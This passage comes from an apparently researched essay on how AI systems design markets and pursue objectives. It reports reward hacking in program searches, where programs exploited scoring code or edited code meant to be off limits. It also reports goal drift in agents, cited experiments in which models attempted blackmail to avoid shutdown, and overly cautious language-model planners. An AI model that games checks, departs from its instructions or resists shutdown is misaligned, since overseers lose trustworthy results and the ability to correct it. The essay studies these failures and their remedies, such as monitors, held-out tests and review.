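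The experiment also did not test the central problem of mechanism design, because a single program controlled all the players and none could refuse to clean when their turn came. Rotation solved a scheduling problem, but the result does not show that self-interested players would accept it.

### What words add to an objective

| Study | What people fixed | What the language model chose | How the designer received its goal |
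| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Template, repair step, simulator and score | One function | A description and scored examples |
| Gasztowtt and colleagues | Games, policy tools and score | Tax rates or rewards | A description and past scores |
| Karten and colleagues | Welfare formula, tax brackets and skills | Tax rates, working hours, workers' satisfaction and the penalty for dissatisfaction | A score to maximize |
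| Wang and colleagues | Economy, tax brackets and the figures shown | Tax rates and the meaning of "best for society" | Words, with two figures as hints |
| Kumar and colleagues | Game, score and its weights | Seven rules of conduct | Scores and records of play |
| Huh and Mohapatra | Games, payoffs and permitted changes | Statements to players and rounds of discussion | Words |
| Gallego | Game, welfare measure and final evaluation | Prompts, feedback, helper functions and number of attempts | A score to maximize |

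A system that is given its objective in words has to interpret them before it can optimize anything. Two solvers that use the same formula for expected revenue will rank any two auctions in the same order, but two language models told to do what is best for society may disagree on the ranking, and one model may change its ranking if somebody rewords the request. When a score selects the rules, the wording mainly affects which rules the model proposes, whereas in TaxAgent the model's interpretation of the wording was itself the objective.

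Interpretation can also help the principal. A model that understood "a fair and prosperous society" in the ordinary sense might avoid the oddities of equality times productivity, such as placing no value on the richest person's money. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, argue that many rules for cooperation between AI agents exist only as text and cannot be fully expressed as numerical functions. They propose that language models revise such rules in response to written criticism of how the rules failed. They describe a method and a plan for testing it, but report no measured results for this part of their work.

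Much stronger models have since replaced those used in all the 2024 and 2025 experiments. Among the 2026 studies, the one by Kumar and colleagues used a 2025 model to evolve its rules, and even the models Gallego used are no longer the newest. Current models would probably need fewer rounds and depend less on a cue such as "You are a mechanism design expert". Their training data also covers more of the published literature, so rediscovering a famous formula is a weaker test of design ability. More capable models would not settle what "best for society" means, because people who understand the phrase still disagree about it.

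## Ways the pursued objective departs from the intended one

An exact formula avoids the ambiguity of a phrase like "best for society", but it can still produce a market that the principal does not want. Suppose a public body sells an item to one buyer, whose value for it is uniform between 0 and 1. At a price of p she buys with probability 1 − p, so revenue averages p(1 − p). Total surplus, which is her gain plus the revenue, averages (1 − p²)/2. The body cares about total surplus but gives revenue extra weight, because revenue lets it cut taxes. It wants total surplus plus half of revenue, which comes to

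0.5 + 0.5p − p².

Revenue is easier to measure than the buyer's gain, so the body writes down only p(1 − p). A computer starts from a price of 0 and at each step raises the price by a tenth of the slope of revenue, 1 − 2p:

| Steps | Price | Revenue (written objective) | Intended value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.184 | 0.562 |
| 5 | 0.336 | 0.223 | 0.555 |
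| 10 | 0.446 | 0.247 | 0.524 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The intended value peaks at 0.5625, when the price is 0.25, and then falls while revenue keeps rising. At the revenue-maximizing price of 0.5, the body is no better off by its own standard than if it had given the item away. Revenue is a good guide to the intended value only up to a price of 0.25, and the revenue figures alone don't show where that point is. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which comes from a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy.

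### Which departures count as drift

The written objective in this example is incomplete because it leaves out the buyer's gain. This omission is constant from the start, but once the price passes 0.25, each step moves the result further from what the body wants. An incomplete objective therefore leads to drift if the designing system optimizes it past the turning point.

A designing system may also satisfy its written objective only approximately. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides this error into three parts. The best rules may lie outside the family that the system can represent, as with affine maximizers. The sample of cases may differ from the real population. The search may stop before it reaches the best rules available. More data and longer training usually reduce the last two errors, so these errors are not drift. They can even help the principal. For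 example, a computer that stops its search after ten steps misses the revenue-maximizing price, and the public body gets 0.524 instead of 0.5.

A simulation can predict people's responses wrongly. If the buyer's value never exceeds 0.8, a price of 0.5 earns about 0.19 on average, not the 0.25 the simulation predicted. This error is constant as long as the rules and the buyers stay the same. It becomes drift if people change their behaviour in response to the rules, or if the search moves towards rules for which the simulation is less accurate, as seems to have happened with the older player models in HCMD-zero.

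Finally, a system may change its aim while working. A language model that is supposed to maximize revenue might start lowering the price after reading a series of complaints from buyers. This is the plainest case of drift, though here it could bring the price closer to what the body wants. A linear program cannot drift this way because its objective is fixed. RegretNet's score does change during training, but engineers choose the schedule for that change.

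### Why written objectives leave things out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the objective given to an AI system with a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that such contracts cannot cover everything. The parties cannot foresee every circumstance, thinking through and drafting more terms costs money, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. The parties also sometimes leave a question open on purpose, because they expect to know more later or to have a judge settle it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel in AI for each of these reasons and conclude that misspecified objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The public body in the pricing example cannot observe what the item was worth to the buyer, so it has a verification problem.

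They also draw on a result in contract theory by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. When an employer can measure only one of a worker's two tasks, strongly rewarding that task takes effort away from the other. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores. Similarly, a shopping platform that can measure clicks but not satisfaction might do better to give clicks a small weight than a large one.

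Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom fill many of them. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her path even if her contract does not mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need a similar way to draw on outside norms. A linear program has none, so Conitzer's solver could prescribe burning a painting without flagging this as unusual. A language model has at least been trained on text about law and custom. It may fill gaps sensibly, but it may also add terms the principal did not want, such as the caution that lowered the scores of Gasztowtt and colleagues' tax planners.

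### How much an omission can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several features of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited. If the robot's optimization converges, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could reduce that feature further to increase one in its objective.

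Their main theorem is more pessimistic. Full optimization eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, however low, whichever features the objective mentions. The theorem requires that changing the world far enough in any direction be either impossible or bad for the person, and that at least one unmentioned feature be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the one before, or requires giving up more to get.

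Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer's utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and its written objective is revenue plus quality. If it raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally, utility rises to 20, when all four are 5, then falls to about 14, when revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0.

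The damage stops there only because this version sets a floor of 0. Markets often have a different kind of floor. In the pricing example, the buyer still gains 0.125 on average at the revenue-maximizing price of 0.5. The theorem assumes that such gains can always be turned into revenue, but a higher price would not do so here, because the buyer's value is private and she can refuse to buy. People who do not take part in a market, such as the users who see job advertisements in ProportionNet's setting, lack this protection.

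Other researchers have asked how the damage depends on the size and pattern of the errors in a score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a score as the intended goal plus an error, and look only at candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. They then raise the threshold and distinguish four outcomes:

- No Goodhart effect: the score stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum.
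- Benign: among the top candidates the score stops being informative, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the goal stays below its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

The pricing example is a weak case because the intended value ends at 0.5, which is below the best possible value of 0.5625 but well above the worst value of 0, reached at a price of 1.

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the effect is benign. For example, if they are independent with variances of 4 and 1, candidates whose score (goal plus error) exceeds a very high threshold m average about 0.8m on the true goal.

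The result is much worse if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. The highest scores then come mainly from errors. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low, and the goal shrinks towards zero as the threshold m rises, in proportion to 1/m² for one distribution of errors and to 1/m³ for another in which extreme errors are rarer. Making extreme errors rarer therefore does not always help, because the link between the errors and the goal also matters. A bug that credits a few strange auctions with enormous revenue would be a heavy-tailed error.

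### Whether the turning point can be known in advance

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance at what point further optimization becomes harmful. That point depends on how the error in the written objective compares with the true goal in extreme cases, and people cannot calculate the error because they cannot express the true goal as a formula. Maier and colleagues consider severe harm a plausible default, because the error can grow in any direction that the written objective leaves open. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization. Their argument concerns general-purpose AI systems, but the claim that the harmful point cannot be known in advance would also apply to auction solvers.

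Experimental results are more mixed. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) built small simulated worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner, and gave each a true reward and an imperfect substitute. As they optimized the substitute more strongly, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. A fall is therefore not inevitable, but because they drew the rewards at random, the result does not show how often one would occur with a human goal.

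They also give a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the true reward. They measure the difference between the two rewards as an angle, and prove that the rule avoids the fall if the designer knows an upper limit on that angle.

The same idea works for the price. The public body counts a unit of revenue as 1.5 and a unit of the buyer's gain as 1, so the buyer's gain is worth two thirds as much. Suppose the body does not know this figure and is sure only that it is at most w. A small increase in the price raises revenue at a rate of 1 − 2p and reduces the buyer's gain at a rate of 1 − p. The increase is certain to help as long as 1 − 2p is greater than w(1 − p), so the body should stop at

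p = (1 − w)/(2 − w).

If w is two thirds, this gives the ideal price of 0.25. If w is 0.8, the body stops at 0.17 and gets 0.556, which is nearly as good. If w is 1, it never raises the price and gets 0.5. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found that stopping early can lose some of the true reward.

So Maier and colleagues' claim is too strong for a principal who can list what the formula leaves out and bound how much it matters. The claim holds for omissions nobody has thought of, since nobody can bound their effect. With such omissions, the principal can find the turning point only afterwards, by checking results against something closer to the intended objective, as the elections in Democratic AI did for the vote formula.

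### Programs that game their score

When a language model searches for programs, the score depends on both the formula and the code that computes it, and the search can exploit flaws in that code. None of the reported cases below involved designing a market, but they are relevant because Liu, Guo and Conitzer's auction rules came from the same kind of search.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, to 67 mathematical problems and observing a "cheating phenomenon". For example, some scoring code checked a condition only at separate points, though it had to hold everywhere, and the search exploited the gaps between them.

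Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments and found that such gaming was a frequent failure. AlphaEvolve could not edit the scoring function, but one program got around this by creating a new type of list and redefining its "length".

Two further cases come from a search for programs that decide which entries a language model keeps in its working memory. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports that the scoring code did not check whether programs stayed within their memory budget, and that the search found a program that exploited this. In another run, a program raised its score by changing code that was supposed to be off limits but that the search software left editable. The researchers added the missing check and discarded the second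 program.

An auction simulator with a similar flaw might not check that the rules sell each item only once, and a search would soon find rules that charge both bidders for the same item. Designers can prevent this by enforcing such conditions outside the code that the model writes. RegretNet's softmax prevents double selling this way, and Liu, Guo and Conitzer's repair step enforces truthfulness in the same way.

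Gaming can also spread during a search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a program with a falsely high score may become the parent of most later programs. The flaw in the score was there from the start, but a growing share of the search then goes into exploiting it.

Participants can game the finished rules too. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a language model by reinforcement learning in 72 simulated systems of rules. In 32 of these, they reconstructed real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. The instructions did not tell the model to look for loopholes, but its strategies covered 61% of those the authorities later closed. The same number of plans sampled from the untrained model covered 54%, so training added only seven percentage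 points. Each time the model found a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, and the model moved on to subtler ones. A designer who tests an auction on simulated bidders that never learn to exploit its rules will overestimate how well it works.

### Agents that depart from their instructions

Experiments on "goal drift" directly test whether an agent's aim changes. The agents traded stocks or set the order of a hospital queue. None of them wrote rules for other people, so these were not market-design tasks either.

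Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt told each model either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news reports and stakeholder emails that favored the opposite goal but contained no order to change. The drift score measured how far the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks fell below the share in a run without such pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gave a score of 0.2. The researchers ran each test 20 times.

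When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models' scores after 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Nearly all the drift disappeared with a more emphatic prompt, in which the stated goal was the model's only one and the other was to be ignored.

The emphatic prompt worked less well when the models first had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested too little in low-emission stocks, although in the hardest versions it kept a few old stocks it should have sold. The models generally drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

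To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. The models seemed instead to repeat the pattern of earlier actions, but the evidence for this is only suggestive because most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

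*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its record of trades still in view, several continued in the same direction. In the longest version of the test with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the investments they had inherited.

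An incomplete prompt caused part of the problem. After a takeover, GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

In a second task, the models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room, while facing pressure from messages and patient deaths to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. They ran this test only five times per setup, compared with ten for the trading task.

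The scores in both studies measure how far the model departs from its prompt, but this written objective may differ from what the principal intends. An email from a pension trustee could be evidence of what a fund's principal wants. A hospital system that starts putting the sickest patients first has departed from its instructions, though perhaps not from what a decent hospital would intend. A real principal would need to know why the model departed from its instructions before calling it a failure.

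Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, and they may recover better. Even so, the takeover result suggests a risk for market design. Gasztowtt and colleagues' planners chose each policy after reading a list of earlier ones. If a government replaced such a planner with a newer model but kept the list, the new model might continue the old one's departures from the intended objective. Giving the new model only the instructions would reduce that risk, but would also discard what could be learned from the earlier policies.

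### Tests, limits and re-approval

A held-out test, which scores the finished rules on cases that the search did not use, can reveal that the rules fit the search data too closely. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports an example in which researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, programs that monitor a language model's internal activity. The evolved probes improved less on the test measures than their search scores had suggested.

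A held-out test that scores rules by the written objective misses whatever that objective omits. Trying the price of 0.5 on a million new buyers would confirm that revenue averages 0.25 but would not measure what the buyers gained. A more useful test would measure something closer to the intended objective, such as the votes of people who have lived under the rules. Designers also have to avoid using the test results to choose between many sets of rules, because the test would then become part of the written objective.

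Models can help with checking. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, has a second agent read each program that passes scoring and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents of new programs. AlphaEvolve's interface included a similar critic that looked for known tricks before a search began. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective against common tricks, but new ones still appeared during the searches. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to exploit rules could also serve as an auditor. A platform could run such a model against a proposed auction before advertisers run their own.

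Maier and colleagues favour limiting optimization itself, by stopping early or using a less expressive model. Whether this helps depends on where the search begins. In the pricing example, stopping after three steps is almost ideal because the price starts at 0. If it started at 1, with the same written objective, the intended value would rise from 0 to 0.5 as the price fell towards 0.5, and stopping early would only make the body worse off.

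Another kind of limit restricts side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot keeps every unmentioned feature at its starting level, any gain on a suitably written objective is a real gain. But a strict limit rules out trades the principal would welcome. For example, the public body could never charge a price above 0 under this rule, because any such price reduces the buyer's gain. Deep GSP's floor under each advertiser's gain is looser because it allows a limited loss.

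The remaining remedy is for the principal to review the results at intervals and approve or change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can guarantee steady improvement, provided the reviews are frequent relative to how fast the system changes things, the system doesn't waste resources, and the principal knows which features matter most to her at that moment. If the system might destroy something valuable for a negligible gain, the only safe choice in their model is to switch it off immediately.

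A public body may need to review the results only a few times. In the pricing example, prices of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give intended values of 0.54, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.54. A body that reviewed the results at each of these prices would notice the decline at 0.4 and could return to 0.2 or 0.3, both close to the best price. It would have to estimate the buyer's gain four times, perhaps with a survey, instead of at every step of the search.

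The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve worked in much this way. They often began with short runs, looked at the results, changed the scoring and restarted before committing to runs of several days. Many worked out what they wanted to ask for only after seeing results. But they were experts who could recognize a bad answer quickly. A tax authority might wait years to see the effects of a new schedule, and Mökander and Schroeder fear that by then the schedule may have changed what taxpayers will accept.

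*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a review at the end of a task may find a problem only after an agent has done most of the work, and that drift is hard to spot because it builds up from steps that each look reasonable. Its method trains a second model to watch an agent as it works and correct it. Such a supervisor could detect that a tax planner had stopped following its instructions, but if those instructions left out something that taxpayers care about, the supervisor would probably keep the planner following them anyway.

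## Tests of whether the designing system has a goal of its own

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what it would take for a tax planner to want anything. Saying that a planner now wants something else because it has stopped following its instructions assumes that it can want things.

In a machine-designed market, the principal, the designing system and the market itself could each have a goal. The principal clearly does; a seller, for example, wants money. The designing system selects rules that score well, which may or may not amount to having a goal. The market, meaning the finished rules and the people who trade under them, may also reliably produce some result. These three may not match. The seller could use a solver that has no goal, and the rules it returns could leave a quarter of her items unsold even though nobody intended that.

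### Learning from consequences

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) builds on a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a system acts only if it has learned to. Suppose a bird finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when that state occurs, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. On Dretske's theory, pecking at red pellets is then an action. A thermostat also responds to an internal state, but its maker built in that response, so it does not act.

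Butlin considers these conditions too weak, because AlexNet meets them. AlexNet is a neural network from 2012 that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with the correct labels, a method called supervised learning. Butlin thinks it has a function, as a heart does, but no goal. A reinforcement learner playing a video game can learn to make a move that scores no points because it leads to a position where high scores are possible. AlexNet cannot learn to do this, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. For Butlin, an agent is a system that has learned to respond to its inputs in ways that produce good results over a whole series of interactions.

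The linear program fails this test. Butlin rules out systems that only plan with a model supplied by a programmer, because they learn nothing. RegretNet learns and meets Dretske's conditions, but it fails Butlin's because the outcome of one simulated sale has no effect on which bidders appear in the next. Its training searches for false bids that the current rules reward, so the rules affect some of the bids the network receives. But each search concerns a single sale, and the network never accepts less revenue in one sale to gain more in another. The AI Economist's planner passes because its tax rates in one year affect what workers own in the next, and it learns from welfare over all ten years.

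Language models are harder to classify. Butlin denies that a model trained only to predict the next word is an agent, since its predictions during training do not affect the text that comes next. But Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, notes that developers typically add reinforcement learning afterwards, and on Butlin's account this could make the model an agent.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on its task. Gasztowtt and colleagues' language models proposed a policy, saw its score and proposed another. If each policy starts with a fresh economy, this is a bandit problem, like finding the best of several slot machines. Butlin says that systems built for such problems are generally not agents, because their choices do not change the situation they face next. If the effects of one policy carry over to the next, the planner can exploit them.

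Even the AI Economist's pass on Butlin's test is less secure than it looks. Gasztowtt and colleagues tested its planner with observations that never varied, and it set taxes that were just as good. A planner with constant observations cannot respond selectively to anything, so it fails the test.

Butlin's test also depends on a system's history. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second network to copy the planner. The copy would set the same rates in every situation, but Butlin says it would not be an agent, because its training was not sensitive to consequences. An inspector who saw only the rates could not tell the two apart and would need the training records.

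### Adapting when the world changes

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit meets this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and stops the water does not, since it would not change if the pipe were wider.

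Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. A mouse that is after cheese will switch. It will also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.

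The same test applies to an auction. Suppose the upper limit of the two bidders' uniformly distributed values falls from 1 to 1/2. Training or solving again lowers the reserve price from 1/2 to 1/4, and the new auction earns about 0.21 on average, while the old rules sell essentially nothing. The finished rules therefore fail the test, but the process that produced them passes.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a thermostat, which they count as an agent only if one includes the process of creating it. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. Similarly, they count reinforcement learning as an agent while it is training a policy, but generally not the resulting policy.

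Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about the policy. He holds that a reinforcement learner remains an agent after engineers stop its training, because what it learned still explains what it does. If engineers froze the AI Economist's planner and workers then began to respond twice as strongly to taxes, Butlin would consider the planner an agent that was doing badly, while Kenton and colleagues would consider it the product of an agent.

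A planner that stays in use can pass the adaptation test in two ways. Its engineers can keep training it on new results, as in the tax system that Mökander and Schroeder imagine. Or it can read those results in its prompt, as Gasztowtt and colleagues' language models did, and propose another rate if a tax starts to bring in less revenue. RegretNet takes only the current bids as input, so it cannot detect that bidders in general have become poorer.

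The linear program adapts only if someone enters new numbers. This could count as adapting, since Kenton and colleagues allow an experimenter to inform a system about a change. But the person who noticed the change did most of the adapting, so it seems more accurate to say that the solver and its user pass the test together.

The method can also show what a system values for its own sake. A mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to the ice if an experimenter makes its position irrelevant to getting the cheese. In the AI Economist, "equality times productivity" places no value on the richest worker's coins. If neither taxes nor trade passed any of her income to the others, training would stop adjusting the tax rates to how she earned it, as long as she remained the richest. An auditor could discover this without seeing the formula.

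Another of Kenton and colleagues' examples is relevant to rules trained on models of people. In it, a recommender system maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of its users rather than their actual clicks. Even this system would adapt to its own influence on people's opinions if engineers had fitted the model to past users, because a change in how content shifts opinions would change the model, and then the recommendations. The same could happen with HCMD-zero's models of its players. If its payouts changed what players considered fair, later training could exploit that change, even though no part of the system aimed to change anyone's mind.

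The market itself usually fails the test. A second-price auction gives the item to whoever values it most, but nothing in the market adapts to preserve that outcome, because each bidder adapts only to her own payoff. If the seller changed the payment rule so that honest bidding no longer served the bidders, they would stop bidding honestly, even if the item then went to someone who valued it less. But if a platform retrains its auction on each week's sales, the auction and the retraining together adapt to increase revenue. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two parts of a learning system have narrower aims than the system they form together.

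*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the answer from Kenton and colleagues' method can depend on how a researcher draws the diagram. Two diagrams of the same mouse, with and without extra variables for how each part works, can give different answers. It also objects that the method returns a yes or no, although goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. It instead proposes measuring how well one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that the system is pursuing a particular goal.

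### Prediction

That idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that taking the intentional stance means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. For some systems, this is the most effective way to predict what they will do. Dennett calls anything we can predict and explain this way "an intentional system, whatever its innards".

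All four designers meet this standard fairly well while they are running. An observer can predict that a solver set to maximize revenue from two uniform bidders will return a reserve of 1/2, without following its arithmetic. The AI Economist's planner is less predictable, because an observer who assumes it seeks welfare can predict that its score will be high but not which tax rates it will choose. A language model's prompt is a good guide to what it will do, though small changes in wording can affect the result.

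Finished rules can also pass this test, as long as people behave as they did in training. For example, an auction that refuses a bid of 0.4 looks like a seller holding out for a higher price. But if bidders' values halve, a seller trying to maximize revenue would lower the reserve price. The finished rules keep it the same, so the prediction fails.

This standard is broad. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) uses a similar one, calling something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and includes image classifiers, which Butlin excludes. A seller who always sets a reserve price of 1/2 because it is a round number would also look like an expert in auction theory, much as the rock looks designed for the pipe.

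The intentional stance also does not identify a single goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that a mouse heading for cheese might want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, RegretNet's rules could be aimed at revenue or at the revenue it would collect if bidders were honest. The two descriptions predict the same results unless a bidder lies. Wandering at random is as good as any other route if there is no cheese, just as every reserve price is equally good for revenue if no bidder wants the item.

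Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) similarly reads Dennett as saying, roughly, that whether something is a goal-directed agent depends on the observer. If so, the intentional stance is useful for predicting what a designing system will do, but it cannot show that a goal is the machine's rather than the principal's, because "it maximizes the seller's revenue" is a good prediction in both cases.

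### Inherited purposes

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984) explains how a new thing can have a purpose before it has done anything useful. A chameleon has a mechanism whose function is to match its skin to whatever it sits on. If it sits on a surface that no chameleon has ever touched, its skin takes on a pattern that has never existed before. That pattern derives its function of matching the surface from the mechanism that produced it.

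The same reasoning applies to Conitzer's divorce example, in which a rule burns the couple's painting if both claim to love it. Perhaps no couple has ever used this rule, but its purpose is still to raise the couple's expected utility, because that is what its designer used the solver for. All four designers and their products have inherited purposes in this sense. If a rule fails because the real bidders differ from the assumed ones, it has malfunctioned, and its failure need not mean that it is pursuing another goal.

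A language model inherits goals from both its developer, through training, and the principal, through the prompt. When Gemini offered players less for cleaning the river than would have maximized the score, it fell short of the purpose in its prompt, but it may have been following its training if its developer trained it to be cautious. Tracing the inheritance identifies both sources but does not settle which should prevail.

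Because Millikan's account gives everything here a purpose, the table compares only the other tests:

| | Butlin: learned from consequences | Kenton and colleagues: would adapt | Dennett: predictable as pursuing a goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear-program solver | No | Only if someone updates its data | Yes |
| Rules the solver returns | No | No | While bidders match the data |
| RegretNet with its training | No | Yes | Yes |
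| RegretNet after training | No | No | While bidders resemble the sample |
| AI Economist's planner with its training | Yes, increasingly | Yes | Yes, but its rates are hard to predict |
| The same planner, frozen | Yes | Generally not | While workers respond as before |
| Language model that reads past results | Perhaps, after reinforcement learning | Yes, if it uses the results | Mostly |

### Goals that training did not aim for

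A system that passes these tests might still have only the goal that someone wrote down for it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the stronger claim that a trained system could have a goal of its own. Training favours systems that score well, and a system can score well by searching for outputs that serve an objective represented inside it. That objective only has to agree with the score on the cases that come up in training, so in other cases the system could competently pursue something that nobody chose.

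Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated something like this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a system on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the system often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Ward makes the general point that a system trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal.

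Running to the end could simply be a habit, so it does not prove that the system had an inner objective of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe. An experiment on a tax planner could help distinguish a habit from an objective. Suppose taxing the highest earners helped the poor in every training economy. The planner might have learned to seek welfare, to take money from the highest earners, or just to set a high rate in the top bracket.

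An experimenter could put the planner in an economy where tax revenue never reaches the poor and let it observe the results. A planner that seeks welfare should lower the top rate. If the planner being tested does not, the experimenter could raise the top bracket's threshold so that the highest earners fall into the bracket below. A planner whose goal is to take money from the highest earners should then raise the rate in that lower bracket, while one that has only learned to set a high top rate would leave that rate on the top bracket. The experimenter could not distinguish these three planners by their high scores in the original economy.

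The four designers differ in how likely they are to acquire a goal of their own. The linear program cannot, because its objective is fixed in the problem it solves. RegretNet uses a fixed calculation to turn bids into an outcome, and its departures from the best rules look like ordinary errors. The AI Economist's planner can do well with constant tax rates, so its task hardly requires an inner goal. Language models are more likely candidates, because they have already been trained extensively before they are given the task.

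Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, go further and say that today's AI systems already pursue goals that differ from those of their creators or users. They attribute this to the fact that a system's objectives are shaped by a mixture of training, prompts and accumulated memories that no person fully controls or observes. They cite experiments in which models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

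Other researchers doubt that language models hold goals steadily enough for this. In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025), Perrier and Bennett dispute the assumption that such systems sustain coherent goals. Ward notes that language models may adapt for arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt. He would more readily ascribe agency to a system that pursues coherent goals across many settings. Karten and colleagues' planner does not fit this description well, since its results fell sharply without one sentence of encouragement. But it used a small model, and newer models keep to a stated goal much better under pressure.

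Good behaviour also would not establish whether a designing system has a goal of its own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a capable system with a different objective may comply because doing so is useful to it. In February 2026 it described the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited, often anecdotal and difficult to interpret. But a designing system could depart from its principal's aim without scheming, for example by openly setting cautious tax rates because training had made it cautious.

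### Whether the goal is only the designer's

A sceptic can accept most of this and still deny that the goal belongs to the machine. Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the example of mental health monitoring software that, when uncertain, overestimates the risk of self-harm and urges the user to seek help. One can say that the software has this goal, but its designers chose to err on the side of caution, and the software's workings alone do not explain why. Popa allows that AI systems may set goals for themselves, but treats these as sub-goals that serve what people designed the system to do. The "fairness alert" in Gallego's experiment is an example of such a sub-goal, since it served an objective that a person had chosen.

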